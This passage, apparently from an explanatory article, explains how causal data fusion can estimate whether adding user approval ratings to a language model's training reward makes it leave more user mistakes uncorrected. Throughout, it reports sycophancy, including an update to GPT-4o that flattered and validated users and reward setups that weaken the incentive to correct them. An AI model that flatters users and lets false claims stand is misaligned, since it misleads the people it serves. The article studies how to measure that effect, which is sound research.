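# Estimating the Effect of a Training Change from Deployment Logs and a Few Randomised Ablations

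## The question and the causal ideas it needs

A company that develops a large language model often changes how it trains the model, for example by adding or dropping a source of text, or by altering the reward, the score that the model is trained to increase through its replies. A *training run* is one complete execution of a training procedure, with its own random seed, and produces one model. A *training change* is a deliberate difference in data, reward or procedure between two otherwise identical training runs. Developers want to know how a given change affects the model's behaviour in public use. They have very large records of ordinary use, but can afford only a small number of controlled training runs. *Causal data fusion* is the part of causal inference concerned with when combining such sources determines an effect that neither source determines alone. The term goes back to *Causal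 inference and the data-fusion problem* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2016).

### The running example

A developer has added users' approval ratings (the thumbs-up or thumbs-down they click beneath a reply) to the training reward, and wants to know whether the model now leaves more of its users' mistakes uncorrected. For example, a user may write that a certain medicine is safe with alcohol when it is not, and the model may reply as if this were true instead of correcting it.

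Something close to this happened in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, aiming to please users and validating their doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days but could explain the shift only tentatively. The update had also changed how the model handled memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together may have caused the shift. Small trials with real users had looked good before launch, but they lacked the right signals for detecting sycophancy, and no pre-launch evaluation tracked it.

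Meta researchers came closer to isolating the ingredient. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three models identically except for the weight (0, 0.1 or 0.3) on a predicted "Love" reaction, a heart users can attach to a reply. They assigned users to the models at random. Love reactions rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3, while helpfulness scores fell further as the weight grew. This is good evidence that rewarding approval increases it, but the number of Love reactions doesn't show whether the models also corrected fewer mistakes.

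The answer is also not obvious in advance. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different standing instructions and had about 400 people discuss policy or revise emails with it. On factual questions where a simulated user pushed back, the uninstructed model scored 59.6%, a version told to put accuracy before agreement scored 81.9%, and a version told to agree almost no matter what scored 8.7%. People rated the accurate version lower than the uninstructed model on respect and satisfaction, but they rated the agreeable version no higher.

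Older kinds of preference data give weaker evidence of the same effect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared the replies that people preferred with those they passed over in three datasets. Preferred replies were more often the more validating ones, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margin was often largest where the user was right. On mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, it ranged from +23.4 points in one dataset to −2.3 in another. This variation is consistent with *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), in which training on human preferences increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are over-represented among the high-reward replies the model already produces. The sign of the effect therefore depends on the developer's raters and starting model, so the developer has to measure it.

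### What each source lacks

A *deployment log* is a record of prompts, replies, model versions and user reactions from ordinary use, in which nobody assigned anything at random. Its weakness is that users choose which model to use. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it, and then also rates it more favourably. Anthropic (2026) found direct evidence of such choices in a report on how people use its Claude models. Paying users used Opus, its most capable class of model at the time, for 55% of their computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of their educational ones. The difference was larger between particular occupations, with Opus used for 34% of software developers' tasks and 12% of tutors'.

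The mix of tasks also changes with the time of year. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because of school holidays, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. A developer who compares the month before a release with the month after is therefore comparing different prompts as well as different models.

A *randomised ablation* is a controlled experiment in which the developer randomly assigns the presence or value of a training ingredient across training runs. (Elsewhere in machine learning, "ablation" often means switching off parts of a finished network.) Random assignment removes the problem of choice, since no user or engineer decides which run gets the ratings. But each run takes a lot of computing. Each of Meta's used 256 high-end graphics processors for one to two days, or roughly 6,000 to 12,000 processor-hours, and covered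 only the last stage of training on a finished base model. For SmolLM3, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) reports 161,280 processor-hours for ablations and debugging, compared with 276,480 for the main run. The team ran over 100 ablations and tested most of its architectural choices on a stand-in with 1 billion parameters. Using a smaller model saves computing, but the developer then learns about a model that nobody will use.

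### Causal graphs and interventions

A *causal graph* is a diagram whose arrows show which variables may directly influence which others. Omitting an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because an arrow allows for an influence of any size, including none, while a missing arrow rules out any direct influence. Two variables that may share an unmeasured cause are usually joined by a dashed, two-headed arc.

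For the running example, a first graph needs three variables: the kind of task, the model version, and the outcome, which is whether the reply leaves a mistake uncorrected. The arrow from version to outcome represents the effect to be estimated. Task has an arrow to version because users pick a model to suit the task, and an arrow to outcome because mistakes are easier to catch in some tasks than in others. Task is therefore a *confounder*, a common cause of two variables that makes them vary together even if neither affects the other.

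Causal theory distinguishes two quantities that are often confused in everyday speech. P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among conversations in which version x was used. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone sets the version to x for every conversation, regardless of what the users would have chosen. On the graph, do(x) deletes every arrow that points into the version and leaves the other arrows unchanged. A randomised experiment physically removes the influences those deleted arrows represent, while an analyst working from a log has to calculate P(y | do(x)).

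The calculation uses a rule called *d-separation*, which shows from the graph alone which variables must be statistically independent once certain others are held fixed. To apply it, we trace every path between two variables, whichever way its arrows point, and check whether the path is open or blocked. Paths are made up of three patterns.

- In a *chain*, one variable affects a second, which affects a third. The training change alters the reply, and the reply alters the user's rating. Holding the reply fixed blocks the path: between two identical replies, knowing which training produced each is no further help in predicting the rating. (If users can see the model's name and rate by reputation, the graph needs a direct arrow from version to rating, and this independence fails.)
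- In a *fork*, one variable affects two others, as task affects both version and outcome. The path is open until the analyst holds the task fixed.
- In a *collider*, two variables affect a third, and the rule reverses. The path is blocked to begin with, and holding the third variable fixed, or any consequence of it, opens the path.

The collider is the least intuitive of these. Suppose half of all replies flatter the user, half of all users are habitual raters, and the two are unrelated. Suppose also that a conversation is rated whenever the reply flatters the user or the user is a habitual rater. Among rated conversations, all of those with occasional raters contain flattery, because these users rate only when flattered, but only half of those with habitual raters do. An analyst who kept only the rated conversations would find that flattery and rating habits are associated, even though they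 are unrelated in the full population.

A set of variables d-separates two others when holding it fixed blocks every path between them. The two variables are then independent given that set in every probability distribution the graph can produce. This lets researchers test some of a graph's assumptions, because data that violate an implied independence are evidence against the graph.

### A worked case of confounding

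Suppose the old and new models each handle half of the traffic and leave users' mistakes uncorrected at the following rates.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes left uncorrected, coding prompts | 2% | 4% |
| Mistakes left uncorrected, advice prompts | 20% | 30% |
| Coding prompts as a share of the model's traffic | 20% | 80% |
| Rate in the raw logs | 16.4% | 9.2% |
| Rate on an equal mix of prompts | 11% | 17% |

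The new model is worse at both kinds of task. It looks better in the raw logs because users give it mostly coding prompts, where both models miss few mistakes. The old model's raw rate is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 20% = 16.4%, and the new model's is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 30% = 9.2%, which is 7.2 points lower. If both models received the same half-and-half mix of tasks, the old model's rate would be 11% and the new model's would be 17%, which is 6 points higher.

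In symbols, with z for the task, the raw comparison uses

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x),

and the causal one uses

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

The two formulas differ only in their weights. The first weights each task by how common it is among users of that version, and the second by how common it is among all users. Bareinboim and Pearl define confounding bias as the difference between the two results. The second formula, the *adjustment formula*, is correct when the variables in z block every path that enters the version through an arrow and none of them is an effect of the version. If expert users prefer the new model and make subtler mistakes, and the log doesn't record expertise, adjusting for the task leaves some of the bias.

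The 20% and 80% are invented and rather extreme, but milder sorting can also make the worse model look better. Suppose there are equal numbers of coding and advice prompts, and users send 34% of the coding prompts and 12% of the advice prompts to the new model, the shares that Anthropic found for developers' and tutors' tasks. With the error rates in the table, the raw error rates are then 12.3% for the old model and 10.8% for the new. If users instead send 55% of the coding prompts and 45% of the advice prompts to the new model, the raw rates are 11.9% and 15.7%. The new model now looks worse, as it should, but the raw difference understates the harm by more than a third.

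The adjustment formula also requires *positivity*, which means that every relevant combination of version and task has a probability above zero. If nobody had asked the new model for advice, the log would have no rate for that combination, and more coding conversations would not provide one. Even when positivity holds, the 6 points are the effect of switching versions, which equals the effect of the ratings only if the two versions differ in nothing else.

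### Identified and precisely estimated

An effect is *identified* when the available distributions and the causal graph determine it uniquely, so that we could calculate it with unlimited data. Formally, it is not identified if two complete models of the world can both fit the graph and generate exactly the same data, yet give different values for the effect.

The traffic example gives such a pair if the log omits the task. In one world, the table above is true, and switching everyone to the new model raises the rate of uncorrected mistakes by 6 points. In the other world, the task influences nothing. The old model misses 16.4% of mistakes on every kind of prompt and the new one misses 9.2%, so switching lowers the rate by 7.2 points. A log of only versions and outcomes would be identical in both worlds. With a million independent conversations for each version, the raw difference would be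 accurate to about a tenth of a point, but the developer still would not know whether the new model was better or worse.

Ablations tend to identify the effect but estimate it imprecisely. If the developer assigns the ratings at random across runs and measures uncorrected mistakes on a fixed set of prompts, the effect on those prompts is identified, but an estimate from four or six runs may be too rough to act on. Adding runs makes the estimate more precise, whereas adding rows to a log that does not record the task still leaves the effect unidentified.

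### What data fusion promises

Bareinboim and Pearl described data fusion as combining datasets that differ in population, in sampling method, or in whether they come from observation or experiment. Health and social scientists commonly averaged the results of such studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Bareinboim and Pearl objected that averaging blurs the differences in design that make the studies useful in combination. They instead list what each source measures and randomises, then use the causal graph to derive a formula for the effect, with each part estimated from a source that can supply it. Sometimes all the sources together determine an effect that no smaller subset of them could.

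An ordinary case comes from nutrition, and Tabell, Tikka and Karvanen (2025), in *Clustering and Pruning in Causal Data Fusion*, use it to illustrate sources that only partly overlap. The question is how far blood pressure would fall if people stopped adding salt to their food. Karvanen, Tikka and Hyttinen (2020), in *Do-search*, answered it without any experiment on salt-adding. From a United States health survey they took the salt-adding habits and sodium intake of 9,957 people. From a meta-analysis of 34 randomised trials they took the effect of salt intake on blood pressure. With x for the habit, z for intake and y for blood pressure, the simplest form of the combination is

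P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) P(y | do(z)).

The survey provides the first factor, and the trials provide the second. The full analysis also adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and similar traits. The formula depends on three missing arrows, whose absence the data cannot confirm: the habit must affect blood pressure only through intake, no unmeasured trait may affect both habit and intake, and none may affect both intake and blood pressure.

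The heaviest salt-adders took in about 1.2 grams more salt a day than people who added none. For those among them with high blood pressure, the estimated fall in systolic pressure was 3.0 mmHg, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 6.2. For the whole population it was 1.2 mmHg, with an interval that included zero, so the estimate is imprecise even though the effect is identified under the graph's assumptions. The 3.0 mmHg estimate also depends heavily on the fitted regression. Its slope for people with high blood pressure, multiplied by the difference in sodium, gives only about 1.4 mmHg, and the terms for age, sex and ethnicity make up the rest. An estimate can be wrong even when the identifying formula is correct, if the statistical model used to compute it is poor.

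The developer hopes to combine sources in a similar way, using the logs to learn what users bring to the model and how they react, and a few ablations to learn what the ratings do to its replies. Whether a given pair of sources is enough depends on the graph, and there is no complete procedure for finding out. Bareinboim and Pearl reported complete solutions for several kinds of fusion problem, meaning that where their algorithm fails, no amount of data will help. Tabell and colleagues point out that the later algorithms of this kind assume that each source measures or sets every variable in the graph. Where sources cover different variables, as in the salt study and in most developers' records, the only general tool is do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(). Nobody has proved that these rules find every possible answer in that setting.

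## When a training change is a well-defined intervention

No combination of sources can identify an effect that the developer has not defined. Let X be 1 if a training run's reward includes users' approval ratings and 0 if it does not, and let Y be the share of users' mistakes that the resulting model leaves uncorrected. The quantity sought, or *estimand*, is

E[Y | do(X=1)] − E[Y | do(X=0)],

where E stands for the average. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, write it as E[Y(1) − Y(0)], with Y(a) for the outcome that would follow if the developer chose a. They apply this notation to many development choices, including the mixture of training data.

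The unit, meaning the thing that receives the treatment, is the training run rather than the conversation. The mistakes occur in conversations, but the developer can only add the ratings to a training run. To define the treatment more precisely than "with ratings", the developer has to state which ratings enter the reward, at what weight and at which stage of training.

For a single run r, the outcome is itself an average over prompts:

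Y_r = Σ_q P(q) m_r(q),

where q is a prompt containing a mistake, P(q) is its frequency in some chosen population of prompts, and m_r(q) is the probability that the model from run r leaves the mistake uncorrected. The choice of population matters. In the earlier traffic example the new model was 2 points worse on coding prompts and 10 points worse on advice prompts. If the ratings were the only difference between the two models, their effect would be 6 points on an equal mix, 3.6 points on a mix with 80% coding, and 8.4 points on a mix with 20%. Using the same P(q) for both values of X also leaves out one consequence of the change. If a more agreeable model attracts more requests for advice, the total number of uncorrected mistakes rises further, and a developer who wants to include that rise needs a different estimand.

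The outer average is over runs. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, name the random starting weights and the order of the data as two influences on the outcome. Y can vary even when both are fixed. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, repeated the same stretch of training from the same saved state, on the same batches in the same order, and still got different results, which they attributed to noise from spreading the work across many processors. The estimand averages over all of this variation. A developer who trains several models and releases the best one would instead want the expected score of the best run, which the ratings could affect differently from the average score if they made runs more variable.

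### Three quantities that resemble it

The difference between two released versions is the easiest of these to obtain, but versions rarely differ in one respect. The April 2025 update changed memory and data as well as the reward, and in a passage that Willison (2025) reposted on his blog, OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial individually. With M and D for the memory and data changes, the difference between the versions is

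E[Y | do(X=1, M=1, D=1)] − E[Y | do(X=0, M=0, D=0)].

A trial that randomly assigned users to the two versions would measure this difference correctly, but would not show how much of it came from the ratings.

Developers also study *routing*, the choice of which existing model answers a query. Frauen and colleagues point out that a router may send harder queries to a larger model, making that model look worse than it is. Assigning queries to models at random removes this problem, but it still compares finished models, each produced by one training run. Meta's trial of the Love reaction compared three models, each trained once with a different reward weight. The trial had a great many users for measuring the effect of moving someone from one model to another, but only one run per weight for measuring the effect of the reward. Love reactions rose with the weight, which makes it less likely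 that the differences came from chance variation between training runs.

Intervening inside a trained network measures what its parts do in that network, not the effect of a training change. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete et al., 2026) contrasts experiments on individual neurons with experiments on training data. If switching off some neurons makes a model correct more mistakes, those neurons contribute to the failure in that model. But a run without the ratings would have adjusted all of the weights differently. The same neurons might serve another purpose in the new network, or other neurons might produce the same failure.

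### Consistency and versions of a treatment

The estimand assumes that "X=1" describes one thing, or several things with the same effect. Formally, this requires *consistency*, meaning that a unit observed with X=1 has the same outcome it would have had if someone had set X to 1. Without consistency, observed outcomes have no fixed relation to outcomes under do(x). *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of "starting breastfeeding", which covers mothers who stop after a few weeks or continue for months, with or without supplements. These differences may affect an infant's weight at three months.

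In *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, VanderWeele and Hernan (2011) write Y(a, k) for the outcome under treatment a when a patient receives version k, for example surgery by surgeon k. The versions do not matter if Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for every pair of versions, a condition VanderWeele called *treatment variation irrelevance*. The versions can therefore differ, as *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* also stresses, as long as their effects on the outcome do not differ meaningfully. VanderWeele and Hernan add that a difference between versions can matter for one outcome but not another. For example, two ways of collecting ratings might produce models that are equally grammatical but differ in candour.

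Three common kinds of training change put this condition under strain.

**Removing a data source.** Developers usually train a model on a fixed number of tokens, the word fragments that it reads. Suppose a developer has a budget of a trillion tokens, of which 60% are web pages, 30% code and 10% forum posts, and drops the forum posts. If the developer scales up the other two sources in proportion, the mix becomes 66.7% web pages and 33.3% code. If web pages alone fill the gap, it becomes 70% and 30%. If nothing fills the gap, the amounts of web pages and code stay the same, but the model trains on only 900 billion tokens. Since the shares must add up to one, no share can change alone, so the effect of forum posts is always relative to whatever takes their place. Filters can also change more than the feature they target. Frauen and colleagues note that filtering out toxic text may remove a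 disproportionate amount of dialect, and that removing duplicates may change how often a fact appears.

Nadkarni and colleagues show how much an effect can depend on which version of a training change is made. They chose facts, such as the capital of France, that OLMo 2 had just learned. OLMo 2 is an open model whose training data and intermediate states are public. They then replaced related documents in the most recent batch of data with unrelated ones and repeated that stretch of training. When they replaced only documents that mentioned both terms in a fact, such as Paris and France, between 0.5% and 4.7% of the batch changed. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. When they replaced every document that mentioned either term, between 17% and 44% of the batch, the learning disappeared. Both procedures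 fit the description "remove the text about this fact". Nadkarni and colleagues warn that large removals also change word frequencies and the mix of subjects, though accuracy on other facts barely moved in their experiments.

**Changing settings along with the data or reward.** A training run also has *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's weights. Wang and colleagues trained a small model with 125 million parameters on DCLM, a public web corpus, and on a version with more duplicates removed. The original corpus gave the better model at one common learning rate, but the version with fewer duplicates did at a slightly higher one. They explain the reversal by analysing a single training step. For a very small step, the change in test error depends on whether moving the weights to reduce training error also reduces test error.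 For a larger step, the curvature of the error surface also matters, so a different dataset can give the lower test error.

Two estimands then compete for the same name. With λ₀ for the existing settings and λ₁ for the best settings after the change, they are

fixed: E[Y | do(X=1, λ=λ₀)] − E[Y | do(X=0, λ=λ₀)]

retuned: E[Y | do(X=1, λ=λ₁)] − E[Y | do(X=0, λ=λ₀)].

Wang and colleagues argue for comparing datasets with each at its own best settings, because the team that trains the full model will tune it anyway. That argument seems right for a developer deciding whether to adopt the ratings. A comparison with the settings held fixed is better for explaining the effect of the ratings themselves.

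There is less evidence on how much retuning a new reward requires. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) studied a simulated spacecraft that learns to land. The best discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count, changed a lot with the weight on one part of the reward, while the best learning rate hardly changed. A simulated lander is very different from a language model, but the result suggests that retuning one familiar setting, such as the learning rate, may not be enough.

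Adding a reward can weaken an existing one even when every setting stays fixed. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used training method, the model writes several replies to each prompt and the algorithm scores each reply against the others. *SAW* (2026) defines the score as the reply's total reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four replies correct the user's mistake and earn 1 point while the other two earn 0, the scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so correcting the mistake raises a reply's score by 2. If a new approval reward then adds 1 point to one reply of each kind, the totals become 1, 2, 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.71. Between two replies with the same approval, correcting the mistake now raises the score by 1.41. The incentive to correct has fallen by 29%, although the developer has not changed its weight. This is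 one way a primary reward can lose influence, as OpenAI described in the passage that Willison reposted, which said that its changes together had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal".

The definition of the treatment should therefore include the choice of algorithm. *GDPO* (2026) shows that the same formula can give different combinations of rewards the same score. In a group of two replies where one earns neither reward, the other scores +1 whether it earns one reward or both. *GDPO* normalises each reward separately before adding them up, which preserves the difference, so adding the same ratings at the same weight is a different treatment under *GDPO*.

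"Adding safety data" may mean adding examples of correcting false medical claims, examples of refusing dangerous requests, or many other things, so its average effect depends on how often teams choose each kind. Suppose the first kind lowers the rate of uncorrected mistakes by 4 points and the second leaves it unchanged. Adding safety data then lowers the rate by 2 points on average if teams pick each kind half the time, and by 3.6 points if they pick the first kind 90% of the time.

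VanderWeele and Hernan show that such an average is a legitimate causal effect. It compares two policies, each consisting of a treatment and the prevailing way of choosing versions. An analyst can estimate it without knowing which version each unit received. In observational data, however, the analyst must adjust for common causes of treatment and version. Their example is a patient's health plan, which may influence both whether the patient has surgery and who performs it. In a company's records, a project's budget could be a common cause if it influences both whether a model gets safety data and how carefully staff prepare the data. Randomising the treatment removes such common causes.

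One argument for averaging over surgeons is that the best surgeon could not perform every operation. This argument is weaker for training data, because a developer can easily copy the best dataset into every run. The developer will therefore usually care more about the effect of each dataset than about the average.

### Soft interventions

A more general reply to the objection that a training change never sets just one variable is that an intervention doesn't have to set a variable to a constant. In a causal model, each variable has a mechanism, a rule that produces its value from its direct causes and from unmeasured factors. The expression do(x) replaces the rule for X with the constant x. Correa and Bareinboim (2020), in *A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions*, also allow other replacements, known as *soft* interventions, and write σ_X for the new rule.

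| Type of intervention | What replaces the old rule | Example from training |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic, or do(x) | A constant | Every run gives the ratings a weight of 0.1 |
| Conditional | A function of other variables | The learning rate is the best one for the reward in use |
| Stochastic | A probability distribution | Each run draws one safety dataset at random from a list |

Their own example is a policy that reduces smoking among people under 21 by 90%. No constant describes such a policy, since some young people go on smoking. With x for smoking, y for lung cancer, w for age and z for other risk factors, the effect is

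P(y; σ_X) = Σ_{w,z} P(w, z) Σ_x P*(x | w, z) P(y | w, z, x).

The new policy determines P*, which for people under 21 is a tenth of the old probability of smoking. The other two factors can be estimated from observational data if the graph has no unmeasured common cause of smoking and cancer. A randomised experiment that tosses a fair coin for each run is also a stochastic intervention, with P*(X=1) = 1/2. Looking only at the runs where the coin gave X=1 gives the distribution under do(X=1).

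For safety data, the corresponding average is Σ_k P*(k) E[Y | do(k)], where k is the dataset. To meet the objection about multiple versions, the developer must therefore state P*. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) lists several other formal treatments of soft interventions but adopts Correa and Bareinboim's as a general one. Correa and Bareinboim also give rules for deriving such effects from data, and in *General Transportability of Soft Interventions* (2020) they proved these rules complete for the large class of problems that involve transferring effects between settings.

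The reply works only to the extent that the developer can write down the new rule. "Add the ratings and let the team retune" is a well-defined treatment if the tuning procedure is explicit, but otherwise its effect depends on that team's habits. The theory also assumes that every mechanism outside the intervention stays the same. If engineers respond to the new reward by filtering the training prompts differently, the filter must be part of σ.

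Several researchers have adopted a rule, described in *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice*, that a variable is suitable for causal study only if interventions on it are well defined. Pearl rejects this in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, arguing that manipulations are only a convenient way of investigating nature and that causal relations exist without them. The dispute hardly affects the approval ratings, which a developer adds or removes by editing the training code. It matters more for a variable such as "how sycophantic the model is", because a developer can lower sycophancy through data, rewards or standing instructions, and each might have a different effect on whether the model corrects mistakes. Even if Pearl's view is right and sycophancy is a cause, a developer still has to choose one of these methods and needs to know its effect.

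### Why one model's log contains no contrast

Suppose that the developer has released one model, trained with the ratings, and has logged a million conversations in which a user made a mistake. X equals 1 in every row, so the probability of X=0 in this log is exactly zero and positivity fails. The sample size is one if we count training runs rather than conversations. If the model left 17% of the mistakes uncorrected, we can estimate that rate from the log to within about a tenth of a percentage point. But the log is equally compatible with a model trained without the ratings leaving 11% uncorrected, in which case the ratings did harm, or 23%, in which case they helped.

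The thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in the log are all reactions to a single model, so they do not provide a contrast in X, which is whether clicks of this kind shaped the model's training. Soft interventions do not help either, because any P* that gives some weight to X=0 requires the missing outcome for X=0.

Logs from many releases would contain both values of X. Suppose a company has made eight releases and used the ratings in the last four. Any other change that was introduced in the fifth release and kept afterwards occurs in exactly the same releases as the ratings, so the company cannot adjust for it and positivity fails again. The sample size is also only eight, however many conversations each release produced.

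Model variants avoid this if the developer trains them from the same starting model, changes only the reward and serves them at the same time, as Meta did with its three weights. The contrast in X then reflects only the change in reward, but each variant requires its own training run.

Comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, takes less compute because they already exist. If the ratings enter the reward halfway through, the earlier checkpoints have X=0 and the later ones X=1, but the later ones have also had more training. Nadkarni and colleagues avoid this by branching, which means training from the same checkpoint on both the original data and altered data. They keep the learning-rate schedule and the order of the other documents the same. Their branches lasted 500 steps for a model with 1 billion parameters and 150 steps for one with 7 billion,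 far less than a full run. Branching measures the effect at the end of the branch, which later training could strengthen or erase.

### Selecting datasets and imposing a property

Variation in X is not enough to estimate its effect if the runs with X=1 also differ in other ways that affect the outcome. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues demonstrated this for training data using simple artificial languages. They generated these with *probabilistic finite automata*, small machines that move at random between states and emit a symbol with each move. Because they knew the machine's probabilities, they could calculate exactly how far a trained network's predictions were from the true ones. They asked how this error depends on how often the machine emits a particular symbol or visits a particular state when generating the training data.

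In their causal graph, the automaton A produces the dataset D, the dataset produces the trained network, and the error M depends on both the network and the automaton. The automaton is therefore a confounder, since it influences both what the data contain and how hard the language is to learn. Let S be the set of datasets with some property, such as exactly 100 occurrences of a symbol. Selecting datasets that happen to have the property gives

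E[M | D ∈ S] = Σ_a E[M | a, D ∈ S] P(a | D ∈ S),

while imposing the property on every automaton gives

E[M | do(D ∈ S)] = Σ_a E[M | a, D ∈ S] P(a).

Selection gives extra weight to automata that tend to produce such datasets. Imposing the property keeps the original mix of automata.

Drawing datasets until one has the target count soon becomes impractical, because the chance of success falls exponentially as the target moves away from the automaton's usual count. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues devised an algebraic method that tracks the probability of every possible count along the automaton's paths, so they could draw datasets with an exact count directly. In three experiments, they trained transformers (the design behind current language models) and the older LSTMs.

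- In the first, a small hand-built automaton combined an easy pattern with a hard one, which requires tracking whether a symbol has occurred an odd number of times. They used 200 settings of its probabilities for selection and 80 for the intervention. The two methods gave different learning curves. As examples of the hard pattern became more frequent, the LSTMs' error fell about ten times lower than the transformers', which levelled off. For each dataset they trained ten networks of each kind and reported the best, so these curves describe the best of ten runs and not the average run.
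- The second used 952 random automata with 50 states each, 97 of which also received the intervention. At low counts the two curves ran in opposite directions. When the researchers imposed the count, more occurrences of a symbol meant less error. When they selected datasets by count, the error rose until about 250 occurrences and only then began to fall.
- In the third, they kept the layout of one 40-state automaton and varied only its probabilities, with 400 settings for selection and 10 for the intervention. The gap between the methods approached or exceeded a factor of ten at some states when counts were low, while at another state the two curves ran nearly parallel.

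The reversal in the second experiment has the same cause as the reversal in the traffic example. The automata that naturally produce few occurrences of a symbol were also easier to learn, so datasets with few occurrences looked better than they were. An analyst with only the selected datasets would have concluded that adding examples of a symbol makes it harder to learn. The third experiment shows that the bias does not depend on mixing very different languages, and that its size at one state is a poor predictor of its size at another.

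The intervention in these experiments is soft, because many datasets contain exactly 100 occurrences of a symbol and the method draws one such dataset at random from those the automaton could have produced. Strings with more occurrences also tend to be longer, so the measured effect can include some effect of length.

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues trained each kind of network at a single size, without varying the hyperparameters, and present the work as a demonstration of method. Their results are strong evidence that selection can reverse the sign of a data effect, but they do not show how often this happens with real training data. A developer likewise can either compare past models whose data happened to be rich in frank advice with the rest, or add frank advice to some runs at random. The developer has no automaton from which to count such advice exactly, so it would have to rely on approximate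 labels. Two labelling methods that classified frank advice differently would produce two versions of the treatment.

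## What deployment logs record and leave out

A log that covers models trained with and without users' ratings allows a comparison that a single model's log does not. To use that comparison, an analyst also needs to know what else differed between the conversations. Each entry in the kind of log that Jin and Syrgkanis describe holds the context the model received, the model used, its reply, a score for the reply and sometimes extra labels such as ratings. Users' follow-up messages are another source of feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that later messages in two public collections of chats often contain negative feedback but rarely positive.

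Logs usually don't record the user's aims or expertise. Someone who writes that a medicine is safe with alcohol may believe it, or may be writing dialogue for a novel. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for replies that could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. It mainly measured the potential for distortion, because a conversation seldom shows what the user values or does next. Logs can also miss later regret, because a user who regrets following the advice may never return to say so.

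A log also doesn't show whether a user's claim was true, so the developer has to label claims afterwards. Sharma and colleagues had a Claude model grade each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. "None" covers replies that correct a misunderstanding, and "mild" covers replies that let a minor factual error stand. Over 95% of the model's grades fell within one level of a human's. That is reassuring about severe cases, but a one-level error can confuse "none" with "mild", and the running example depends on that distinction.

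Deployment logs also leave out what went into training the model. At best they record the model version, which the developer must match to its own training records. An outsider cannot infer the reward function from the model's behaviour because, as Frauen and colleagues point out, different reward functions can produce the same outputs.

### Privacy rules and summaries

Privacy rules limit which variables an analyst can join. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single transcripts, so they could not follow a user from one conversation to the next. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) linked survey answers to automated labels of the same users' conversations, but linked neither to other metadata. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) uses chat histories donated by users in four countries. Its public data join each conversation's topic, intent and month to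 the participant's age, gender and country, but omit the text and the model version.

Companies also publish summaries instead of conversations. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) tested what this loses by assigning whole clusters of related Claude conversations to occupational tasks. The pattern of use across occupations was much the same as when conversations were classified one at a time.

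A causal estimate needs more than such totals. Suppose one summary gives uncorrected mistakes by task and another gives model choice by task. In the earlier traffic example, the first would show that the two models together missed 3.6% of mistakes in coding prompts and 22% in advice prompts, and the second would show that 80% of coding prompts and 20% of advice prompts went to the new model. Both summaries would look the same if the models were equally good at each task and switching had no effect. A single table of mistakes by task and model would show whether the models differed on each task, and it could still contain only aggregates.

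Minimum group sizes can leave cells empty in such a table. In a study of over a million ChatGPT conversations, an outside vendor held the data on users' jobs and demographics, and researchers could run only pre-approved aggregate queries, according to Harvard. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* notes that the results covered only groups of 100 or more users. If only 60 users asked the new model for advice, such a rule would hide their error rate, and the analyst could not apply the adjustment formula even though positivity holds.

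### The causal graph of a log

Let U be the user's aims and expertise, Q the prompt, V the model version, M the reply, Y whether the reply leaves a mistake uncorrected, and R the user's rating (or the lack of one). The training change affects the conversation only through V. The other arrows are listed below.

- U → Q and U → V: users with different aims write different prompts and pick different models.
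- Q → V: a router may choose the model after reading the prompt.
- Q → M and V → M: the prompt and the version together produce the reply.
- Q → Y and M → Y: whether a mistake stands uncorrected depends on what the user and the model wrote.
- M → R and U → R: the rating depends on both the reply and the person.

When a developer uses the rating R as the outcome, U is a confounder that the log does not record, because it affects both V and R. Jin and Syrgkanis likewise draw a graph in which a hidden user state influences both the choice of model and the score. When the outcome is Y instead, the user's expertise affects it only through the prompt or the choice of version, so holding the full prompt fixed blocks every path that confounds V and Y.

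This works only if Q contains everything the model received. If the model also draws on memories of earlier chats and the log omits them, U affects the reply directly. The analyst should also use only the first message of each conversation. The second message responds to the first reply, so the version affects it, and adjusting for it could remove part of the version's effect or add a new bias. Because very few prompts occur twice, analysts replace the text with a coarse description such as "medical advice", and differences in expertise within that category can again bias the comparison.

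### When users or routers choose the model

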